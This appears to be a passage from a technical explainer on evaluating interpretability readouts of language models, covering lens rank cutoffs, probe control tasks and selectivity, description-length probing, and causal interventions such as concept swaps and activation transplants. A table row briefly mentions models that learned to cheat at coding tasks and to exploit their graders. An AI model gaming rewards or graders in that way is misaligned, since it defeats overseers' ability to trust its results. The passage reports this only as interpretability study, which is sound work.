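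The area score doesn't account for the layer at which a lens finds a concept. Suppose the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first from layer 45 to layer 90, and the logit lens does so only from layer 80 to layer 90. Both get the full score, because success at any layer is enough. The logit lens works best in late layers, so whenever a concept stays in the residual stream that long, the score doesn't reflect the Jacobian lens's advantage in earlier layers. That advantage matters for working out when a computation happens. The team's layer-by-layer comparison suggests the advantage is real, because between about layers 38 and 58 the Jacobian lens starts to recover intermediate concepts and the logit lens mostly doesn't.

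The score also measures only how often the lens finds what the researchers already know to look for. It doesn't penalise a lens for the other tokens in its top $k$, which may be sensible or nonsense. Someone who uses a lens to discover what a model is computing needs to know how many of the listed tokens are wrong, and the score doesn't measure this.

The results also do not carry over to longer words. In a further test on 126 multi-hop prompts, with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens's top-10 success fell sharply as the concepts got longer. When the concept was "photosynthesis", its closest result was "phot".

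The team also used the same area score to compare versions of the Jacobian lens. The formula in the first section takes derivatives of the final layer, but for Sonnet 4.5 the team uses the layer before it by default. Including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readout, perhaps because that layer mainly adjusts the next-token prediction. Stopping one layer earlier improved the area slightly. The number of prompts in the average made little difference, and ten were enough to outscore both other lenses. The Jacobian lens's lead is therefore unlikely to come from a lucky choice of settings.

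### Choosing k

An area covers a range of cutoffs, but most experiments use one. Gurnee and colleagues use several different ones in the same work.

| What they looked for | k | Where it had to appear |
|---|---|---|
| A topic or result the model was told to think about while copying text | 1 | Any layer and position |
| The language of a passage, or numbers during character counting | 3 | Counted token by token |
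| "damn" or words starting with "fail", after an instruction not to think of something | 5 | Any copied token, in the middle layers |
| The name of a grammatical or stylistic property, such as "past" | 10 | Counted token by token |
| Words for deception, in a model that had learned to cheat at coding | 10 | Start of the reply, summed over middle layers |
| Words from a list | 25 | Best middle layer at each comma |
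| "reward" and "bias", in a model trained to exploit its graders | 25 | Start of the reply, summed over middle layers |

The test with the smallest $k$ in the table isn't necessarily the strictest. With ten copied tokens and 25 layers, a top-1 criterion that accepts any cell gives the target 250 chances to rank first. The extra chances don't appear to have caused many false positives in that experiment, since the success rate was close to zero when the model wasn't told to think about the target. For the word lists, the team also varied $k$ and found that the main patterns held.

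The main objection to lenient criteria is that a researcher can choose $k$ after seeing the ranks. The researcher can also change the metric, for example by switching from a mean log rank to a median if one outlier worsens the score. In the invented example above, the supporters of A and of B could each publish a favourable score without reporting a false number. A large $k$ also makes chance matches more common, especially for frequent tokens.

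The usual reply is that researchers should fix $k$ before they see the test data. Ni and Zou (2026) did this in *Silent Dissent*, which studies whether models that give in to a majority still represent the premise of their original answer. A model completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located". Scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answers again. Ni and Zou look for the intermediate entity, here Spain, in the residual stream at the position where the second answer begins.

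An entity's name may have several words, so giving it a single rank requires a rule. The rule takes the first token of each content word, leaving out generic words such as "University", ranks each token against the full vocabulary, and keeps the best rank. For the Technical University of Munich, if the tokens for "Technical" and "Munich" rank 4,000 and 60, the entity's rank is 60. If Munich is also the answer to the question, the rule discards that token, because a match could come from the answer, and the entity's rank becomes 4,000.

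This rule gives an entity with three content words three chances to pass. It can also count a university as found when the lens has found only the city in its name. To allow for such easy matches, Ni and Zou subtract the top-$k$ rate of a control entity, which they draw at random from the same category and which is absent from the dialogue. Their score is this difference averaged over a band of layers that they chose beforehand.

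They had planned to use $k = 10$. On the development data for their first model, Qwen3.5-4B, no layer met their criteria at that cutoff, so they switched to $k = 100$ before running any test and kept it for all four models. The larger cutoff still covers less than 0.1% of each vocabulary, and on the development data the control entity ranked in the top 100 only 2% to 5% of the time. They later recomputed the results at other cutoffs and without any cutoff. The table covers models that gave in to three peers. Its last column shows how many powers of ten separate the original entity's rank from the control's.

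| Model | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 500 | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

At $k = 10$ there is almost no signal, and exact match could hardly have found more. Without a cutoff, however, the original entity outranks the control in every model, by a factor of about 25 in Qwen3.5-4B and about 3 in Qwen3.6-27B. Defenders of rank criteria have this kind of signal in mind, though it is modest. If an entity is at rank 300 and its control is at rank 900, the readout carries some information about the entity, but nobody reading the list would notice it.

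A larger $k$ doesn't always raise this kind of score. Qwen3.5-4B's score falls from 0.85 to 0.70 as $k$ rises from 100 to 500. The original entity can't lose matches as $k$ rises, so the control must have gained at least 15 percentage points more than the entity did.

Ni and Zou fixed $k$ in advance, so they couldn't choose a cutoff to suit their test results. But their comparison between lenses still depended on the cutoff. For Gemma, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens by 0.19 at $k = 100$ and by 0.07 at $k = 500$. With no cutoff, the logit lens was slightly ahead, because it also ranked the original entity above the control, but mostly outside the top 100. Removing the cutoff also eliminated the difference between the lenses for Qwen3.6-27B, but not for Qwen3.5-4B or Llama.

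Publishing the whole curve of success against $k$, for both the target and the control, addresses this problem better than any single cutoff. Readers can then see that the evidence for the original entity in Gemma holds at $k = 100$, at $k = 500$ and with no cutoff, while the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens only near the top of the list. Fixing one $k$ in advance is still useful, because otherwise a researcher could highlight whichever point on the curve came out significant.

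## The case for comparing trained probes with shuffled controls

A trained probe may return the right value because the model computed it, or because the probe learned from its training labels how to compute it. Exact match and ranks can't distinguish these cases, since both depend only on the probe's output. Some researchers therefore hold that a trained probe's accuracy means nothing without a control. The control is the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained in the same way on labels that carry no information about the property.

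A probe can label parts of speech accurately even if the model doesn't represent them. "Table" is nearly always a noun and "sing" is nearly always a verb, so a probe that recognises the word in an activation can memorise such pairs during training and do well on new sentences. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to training a network to classify photographs, which nobody takes as evidence that the camera learned to classify them.

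### Control tasks and selectivity

The paper behind that post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. The real task is to assign one of 45 parts of speech to every word in a collection of English sentences. The control task uses the same sentences:

1. List every distinct word, or word type, in the collection.
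2. Draw a random label for each word type from the same 45, with common labels more likely so that the overall frequencies stay similar.
3. Give that label to every occurrence of the word. If "table" draws "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.

The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

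$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The language model can't have learned the random labels, because Hewitt and Liang assigned them after it was trained. A probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label. A probe that did this perfectly would make errors only on words missing from its training data, for which it would predict the most common label. If 3% of held-out words are new and that prediction is correct for 15% of them, the probe's accuracy is 1 − 0.03 × 0.85, or about 97.5%.

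Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers instead of a transformer's attention layers. These are the results for the first layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can memorise far more arbitrary labels than the linear probe. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, didn't help, and the large MLP's selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Even the linear probe memorised many arbitrary labels, so using a linear probe doesn't guarantee that it won't memorise.

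The control task measures how much a probe can memorise when memorising is the only way to fit the labels. The probe may memorise much less when the real labels follow a simpler pattern, so selectivity isn't the share of the accuracy that comes from grammar.

The comparison between ELMo's layers shows how much the choice of score can matter. The table includes a baseline in which an untrained network processes ELMo's initial word vectors.

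| Source of the activations | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| First layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| Second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

Both probes are more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second. Earlier studies favoured the first layer for its accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage may come from word identities, which are easier for a probe to read close to the input.

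The numbers are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. From the first layer to the second, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real task and by 6.0 points on the control task. Selectivity therefore rises only because memorising gets harder. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* rightly claims only to have reopened the question of which layer better represents parts of speech.

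### Control tasks and shuffled labels on six examples

Many researchers use a simpler control, in which they randomly reassign the real labels among the examples and retrain the probe. Barez and colleagues even describe a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, without requiring that each word keep its label. That requirement makes a large difference, as six invented examples show.

| Set | Phrase | Real label | Control task | Shuffled labels |
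|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | a long **walk** | noun | verb | verb |
| Training | the **table** | noun | verb | noun |
| Training | they **sing** | verb | noun | noun |
| Held out | we **walk** home | verb | verb | noun |
| Held out | a wooden **table** | noun | verb | verb |
| Held out | birds **sing** | verb | noun | verb |

Suppose a probe can only recognise a word and recall its training label. On the real task, it gets "table" and "sing" right and "walk" wrong. On the control task, it gets all three right. With the shuffled labels, it fits the training examples perfectly but gets none of the three right.

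Another shuffle could give the probe two out of three. Its average over all twenty ways of arranging three nouns and three verbs is 40%. The average is below 50% because, once one occurrence of a word has its label, only two of the other five labels match. In a large dataset with equally many nouns and verbs, the average is 50%, and no probe can beat that, however much it memorises. Memorising can help a probe on held-out data in the control task, but not when the labels are shuffled.

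A shuffled-label control is worth running because it shows what the whole procedure scores when the labels are unrelated to the text. If 80% of the labels are "noun", the shuffled score can reach 80%, so a score of 82% on the real labels is unimpressive. If the shuffled score is well above the share of the most common label, information about the test labels has leaked. Test examples may have ended up in the training set with their labels, or the researcher may have picked the best of fifty layers by its test score. The control can miss a leak when the same sentence appears in both sets, because shuffling can give the two copies unrelated labels.

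Researchers have to use training accuracy to measure memorisation of shuffled labels, because test accuracy would stay at chance. For this reason, *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018), a study of how many adjustable parameters a task requires, reports only training accuracy for digit images with shuffled labels. *Pareto Probing* (2020) likewise measures a probe's complexity by its training accuracy on shuffled labels.

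In the running example, the closest equivalent of a word type is the pair of numbers in the bracketed sum. A control task could assign the same random value, such as 33, to every prompt that starts with 4 + 17. This works only if the held-out prompts reuse pairs from training, perhaps with a different multiplier. Using only new pairs in the held-out prompts is the better design because it directly rules out memorised pairs, but the control task is then no more informative than shuffling, and selectivity adds little. Neither control would detect a linear probe that adds the two numbers itself, since it would predict real sums accurately but not random ones.

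Lenses have no labels to retrain on, so the comparable check is to score each finished readout against another example's target.

### A random-label score of 0.33

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, studied whether a model's activations reveal that the documents supplied with a question are inadequate. They paired each question with five documents in three versions. One document supports an answer in the first version, none does in the second, and two support different answers in the third. Linear probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt and identified the version with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. When the team retrained the probes on shuffled labels for 13 of the models, the average accuracy was 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013.

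This is what guessing would produce, since the three versions are equally common. With 1,435 held-out examples, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\,/\,1435} \approx 0.012.$$

The control is therefore good evidence that neither uneven classes nor leaked test labels inflated the real scores, and that 0.91 is well above chance.

Huq and colleagues go further and conclude that the classifier isn't "simply separating arbitrary classes". The score of 0.33 can't support this, because a probe with unlimited memory trained on shuffled labels would also score 0.33 on held-out questions, just as the memorising probe fails on shuffled labels in the six examples. The classifier's training accuracy on the shuffled labels would have been informative, but they don't report it.

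The control also doesn't show what the probe detects. To create the conflicting version, the team copied the supporting document and changed the answer in the copy. A probe could recognise these cases because they contain two nearly identical documents, even if the model didn't represent the contradiction. Shuffling the labels also breaks the link between this cue and the labels, so the control would score 0.33 whether the probe detects the contradiction or the duplication.

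In the study, a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 0.356, so giveaway words can't explain the result. But such a classifier would hardly detect that two documents resemble each other. For two models, the team machine-translated the documents of 60 examples into another language and back, and the probes still scored 0.83 and 0.80. Near-copies would probably remain near-copies after translation. A more telling control would give the model two copies of the supporting document that agree. If the probe classified them as conflicting, it would be detecting duplication.

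### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too powerful. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between a property $T$ and an activation $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before seeing the activation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We can't compute $H(T \mid R)$ exactly, but a probe's average prediction loss can't fall below it. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound.

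For English parts of speech, the entropy $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits. The strongest probe that Pimentel and colleagues trained on BERT, an early transformer, left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the activations contain at least about 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. A weaker probe that left 0.60 bits would have given a lower bound of only 3.01 bits for the same activations. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

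They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so a researcher who maximises selectivity will favour probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Pimentel and colleagues do want a baseline, but they change the activation instead of the labels. A control function $c$ removes the context from an activation and keeps only the identity of the word. The gain is the information lost in this step:

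$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R).$$

With fastText, which supplies one fixed vector per word, 0.39 bits of uncertainty remained in English. The estimated gain from context is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of $H(T)$. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. It always did better on grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, but by at most 12%.

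The main difficulty with this approach follows from a theorem in the same paper. If a model gives different sentences different activations, its activations contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentences do. Mutual information therefore can't show that the model has computed anything. For example, the text "( 4 + 17 )" contains as much information about the sum as the activations of a model that has computed 21.

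The experiments also show that a probe trained on limited data can fail to extract information the activations contain. In Basque, the estimated gain was −0.06 bits, but the true gain cannot be negative because a BERT activation already contains the word's identity. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that simple probes may measure how easily information can be extracted, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. Defenders of selectivity can reply that this is what they wanted to measure. They are right when the claim is that a value is linearly decodable, since a stronger non-linear probe would test a different claim.

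Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, combine the two positions. They count only information that a chosen family of probes can use, and they measure what an activation adds to a baseline such as the word's identity. After accounting for fixed word vectors this way, they found that parts of speech are accessible at deeper layers than previous work had suggested. This is better evidence than the ELMo reversal because it controls for word identity on the real labels and doesn't depend on how well a probe memorises random ones.

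### Measuring effort in bits

Accuracy measures how well a trained probe predicts the labels, but not how much data or how many parameters it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the activations.

In the online version, the sender transmits a first block of $t_1$ labels without any prediction, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block and use the predicted probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the last block. If block $i+1$ contains labels $y_j$ for activations $h_j$, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks, the total length over $S$ blocks is

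$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j \in \text{block } i+1} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid h_j).$$

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits to encode. If the probe then gives the correct labels a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, those blocks take 9.7 and 4.4 bits, for a total of about 24. If the probe has to memorise the labels word by word, the probabilities might be only 0.5 and 0.7, for a total of about 71. With enough data, the probe might become equally accurate on both sets of labels, but the code for the memorised set would still be longer because the probe was slower to learn it.

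Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains the word vectors before the model adds context.

| Layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Code length: real | Code length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

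At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task's random labels than on the real ones, but it needs far more bits to encode them. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer was higher on the control task eight times, but code length was always shorter on the real task. A second method, which removes unnecessary units during training, supported the code-length result. At layer 0, it kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real task, compared with 214 and 137 for the control task.

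The two methods rank ELMo's contextual layers differently. Selectivity is higher at layer 2 (7.9 points, compared with 5.6 at layer 1), but the code for the real labels is shorter at layer 1. Code length measures more directly how easily one can read parts of speech from a layer, because it doesn't depend on the difficulty of an unrelated memory task. Selectivity is more useful as a warning that word identity could account for a high score.

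Probes evaluated by description length also need controls. A length of 96 kbit means little by itself, and description length grows with the size of the dataset. Voita and Titov use control tasks to show that their measure works.

### Selectivity in studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied control tasks to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, with data in six languages. Their probes predicted a word's inflection, such as past tense, and its lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most languages but close to zero for lemmas, even though linear probes identified 80% to 100% of lemmas in the earliest layers.

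They conclude that models memorise lexical relationships but learn general rules for inflection. The scores don't support that conclusion, because a control task measures how well the probe can memorise, not how the model acquired its knowledge. The lemma task also closely resembles a control task. "Walked" nearly always has the lemma "walk", so a probe can memorise the answer for each word. We should therefore expect selectivity near zero however the model stores lemmas.

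*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity over a model's training and shows that it can overstate or understate what the activations encode. For statistics of short word sequences, no sequence appeared in both the training and the test set. The control probe did worse than a constant guess and got a negative $R^2$, so subtracting its score raised selectivity above the real probe's score. For the length and depth of grammatical dependencies, selectivity was negative throughout training. These properties depend more on context than on the word, so memorising a random label per word was easier than decoding them. Selectivity still rose steadily, which suggests that the activations contained some information about these properties.

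In other studies, the control has no effect on the result. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), a study of forecasting models, not language models, draws a new random label for every token. The paper acknowledges that this control stays at chance by construction. In one comparison, selectivity rose by 26.70 points and raw accuracy by 26.71.

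*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives the best recent example of a control that changed a conclusion. It examines function vectors, which are activations that make a model perform a task when added to its processing. MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units seemed to recover object colours from these vectors in six models, with top-10 scores of at least 0.82. Control probes did as well or better in every model, so the study rejected all six results. In one Gemma 2 model, the control scored 0.963 and the real probe 0.882. There are few common colour words, so a top-10 criterion is probably easy to meet with any labels. These probes therefore provide no evidence that the vectors contain colour information, although they may still contain it. On a task about broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", the real probes for two Gemma models scored at least 0.93 and their controls at most 0.20.

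Shuffling labels can be much more informative if it preserves the relationship between the labels and a suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels only among activations from the same position. A probe that detects only position would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels.

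All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also preserves position, by swapping whole sequences of labels between inputs. On one of its tasks, involving nested brackets, the real probes were always right, while the controls were right about 24% of the time, the accuracy achievable from position alone.

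To check that a probe for the bracketed sum in an arithmetic prompt does more than read the first number, a researcher can shuffle the sums only among prompts that start with the same number. Prompts that begin with 4 would swap labels such as 21, 9 and 15, so the first number would remain as informative as before. A probe that beats this control must be using other information, which could be the computed sum or just the second number.

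## The case for requiring an intervention

A probe could pass all the tests described so far and still read a value that has no effect on the answer. Its score depends only on the activations in one cell and the labels. Replacing the weights in every layer after layer 30 with random ones would stop the model from answering correctly, but a probe trained at layer 30 would score exactly as before. The Jacobian lens does depend on the later layers, but only through their average effect.

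Some researchers require an intervention because they hold that no decoding score, however strict, can show that a model uses a value. A single correct change could be luck, such as the answer 69 after an edit replaces a sum of 21 with 31. But an edit that merely disrupted the calculation would be unlikely to also give 31 when the sum is set to 12 and 51 when it is set to 22.

### Removing a property from BERT

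An early version of the test removes information instead of changing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe with weights $W_1$, then applied a projection $P_1$ to each activation $h$ to remove everything the probe responds to, so that $W_1 P_1 h = 0$. They trained a second probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

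Any large edit can do damage, so "Amnesic Probing" also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy starts at 94% because it could see the words it had to predict in these runs.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy: no edit | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
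| Parts of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

The last row is evidence against relying on decoding. A probe finds the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing this information doesn't reduce word-prediction accuracy at all. Removing part-of-speech information lowers it by 32 points, far more than the random edit does. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because the edit removes 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and the random edit lowers accuracy almost as much.

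Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy and the effect of removal were almost uncorrelated across six properties. With only six properties, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the result for phrases is better evidence than the lack of correlation.

Even that result is narrow, because the team made the edit after BERT's last layer. It shows only that the word-prediction step doesn't need phrase boundaries, which earlier layers may already have used. When the team hid the words to be predicted and edited the middle layers instead, removing phrase boundaries did reduce accuracy somewhat. The method also leaves behind any information that linear probes can't find, and it removes anything that correlates with what they can find. Later layers sometimes recovered a property after the edit.

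### Swapping one concept for another

Removal tests only whether information matters to the answer, not its causal role. To test the role, Gurnee and colleagues swap one concept for another in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using the directions of the Jacobian lens. Let $v_s$ be the direction for the concept in the activation, such as "spider", and $v_t$ the direction for its replacement, such as "ant". The edited activation is

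$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [\,v_s \;\; v_t\,], \qquad c = V^{+}h.$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amounts $c_s$ and $c_t$ of the two directions that best reproduce $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps these amounts. The part of $h$ outside the two directions stays the same.

Suppose $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (5.6, 0.8, 2)$. The activation contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", plus 2 units of something unrelated. After the swap, it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", which gives $h' = (4, 4, 2)$. The dot products of $h$ with $v_s$ and $v_t$ are 5.6 and 4, which overstates "ant" because the two directions overlap.

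Multiplying out the formula gives

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

The swap therefore makes a large change only if the activation contains much more of one concept than of the other. If the activation contains neither, the swap barely changes it.

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations at every token position of a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, the model was going to end a line of verse with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

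The team then ran the test on 50 questions that require two steps of factual recall. They picked each replacement at random from the same category and counted a success only if the answer that fitted the replacement ranked first. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The gap between the models is eight questions and could be due to chance, but random damage would be unlikely to put one particular wrong answer first in more than half of trials.

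A harder test applies the same swap to several questions. If the model retrieves facts using the country represented in the activation, replacing France with China should change its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. All three changed as predicted. Across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. The swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words.

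A failed swap doesn't show that the model ignores the value. Swaps mostly failed when the original concept's direction was only weakly present before the edit, in which case the formula makes only a small change. The model may also handle small numbers differently, or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't capture. Despite the zero for number words, lens swaps can work on numbers, since they changed the model's reports of character counts in an experiment described below.

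Interventions can also distinguish lenses that perform similarly as readouts. The Jacobian lens did only modestly better than the logit lens on multi-hop questions. But removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction. Both lenses often find the concept, but the Jacobian lens's direction is closer to the one that affects the answer.

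### Splitting a probe's direction

The same technique can show which part of a trained readout matters. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a simple probe for the intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split this direction into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

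| What the swap exchanged | Trials in which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two concept words | 60% |
| Lens part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the probe's direction thus influences the answer much less than the small lens part does. Training a probe for accuracy wouldn't reveal this, because a direction that correlates with the concept makes the probe more accurate whether or not later layers use it.

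The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by changing the lens coordinates in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that its effect passes through the lens directions. This is plausible, but holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept in place, and some of the drop from 28% to 6% may come from that concept counteracting the edit.

### A readable value that the answer ignores

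Interventions would add little if models always used what a lens can read from them. To test whether they do, Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. They gave the model four kinds of task and swapped the passage's language for another in the lens coordinates at the question's tokens. The table shows the results for a Spanish passage with French swapped in.

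| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to find another fact, such as a famous author | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. But across the eight passages, the swap changed nearly every answer in the first two tasks and had little effect on the other two. A positive readout is therefore not enough to show that the model is using the value for a given task.

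The experiment shows that the readable value at the edited tokens controlled some answers but not others. It doesn't prove that the model continues the passage without using the lens direction anywhere. The edit changed the question's tokens but not the passage's, so the model could have picked up the original language from the passage.

Whether a model uses a direction can also depend on the task and the layer. In a related experiment, a sentence hinted at a concept such as France, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in layers 38 to 54 (on the team's scale of 0 to 100) hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it was supposed to avoid France. Removing the direction in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either case.

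### A value that the readout misses

The opposite case involves line length. A model that continues a passage with fixed-width lines needs to track how far along the line it is. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eleven such passages. When it simply continued the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, but numbers almost never appeared among the lens's top three tokens.

When the model was asked for the length of a line in one passage, number tokens appeared at twenty positions, and the model answered 46. When it was asked for the first letter of that number, number tokens appeared at even more positions, although it only had to write "F".

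The model can evidently track line length in a form the lens doesn't show, and produce a readable number when a question requires one. A negative readout is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the information or isn't using it.

The team also replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. This changed the reported length to 65 and the first letter to "S", but it didn't move the line breaks. The unchanged line breaks add little evidence beyond the negative readout, because the lens coordinates held hardly any number content for the swap to exchange. Showing how the model places line breaks would require finding the form in which it stores the length and editing that.

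### Transplanting whole activations

Researchers can also combine an intervention with trained probes. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out their working before answering. For each variable, the team trained a separate linear classification probe at every layer and token position, using 10,000 problems. No sum from the training set, such as 2 + 3, appeared in the test set.

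Before Qwen2.5-7B began its working, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best probe for A 17.9%. During the working, these figures rose to 100% and 97.4%. The 17.9% for A is probably no better than guessing, because five of the nine models tested had the same accuracy of 17.8%, as one would expect if their probes always returned the most common digit. The 50.5% for B, however, could mean that the model had partly worked out B while it read the problem.

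To see whether this early information mattered, Kudo and colleagues ran the model on a second problem with different numbers. They copied its activations for one equation, four layers at a time, into the run on the first problem, and counted a success if the model then wrote the second problem's value. When the model was about to write B = 5, replacing the activations for "B = 2 + 3" in its own working often changed the result. Replacing those for the same equation in the original problem had almost no effect in Qwen2.5-7B, even though the probe had reached about 50% there. Some other model families showed a weak effect.

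Before the working, a probe's accuracy in reading a value was also weak evidence of whether the model needed that value. When a problem contained a variable that the answer didn't require, the probes read it at that stage with 43.7% accuracy, close to the 47.7% for B, which the answer did require.

The transplants replace the whole activation, including the model's record of the digits 2 and 3, rather than editing it only along the probe's direction. A success therefore shows that something in those activations determines the result, but not that the sum does. The same caution applies to the transplants of stored activations in Brauer and colleagues' filler-token study. Kudo and colleagues acknowledge that activations carry mixed information and that patching may introduce noise.

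The failed transplants also need careful interpretation. The working repeats "B = 2 + 3", and the team left this copy unchanged when they edited the original problem, so the model could calculate B again from the copy even if it had already worked it out. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need the early value once the working is there, which is enough to support Kudo and colleagues' claim that the answer depends on the working. It doesn't show that the model would ignore the early value if it had to answer immediately.

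### Edits outside the normal range

Critics of interventions object that an edited activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces, so its effect on later layers may reveal little about ordinary processing. A coordinate swap reduces this risk because it uses amounts already present in the activation, but the combination may still be unnatural. After the swap in the spider example, the swapped coordinates correspond to an ant, while the rest of the activation may still fit an animal that spins webs.

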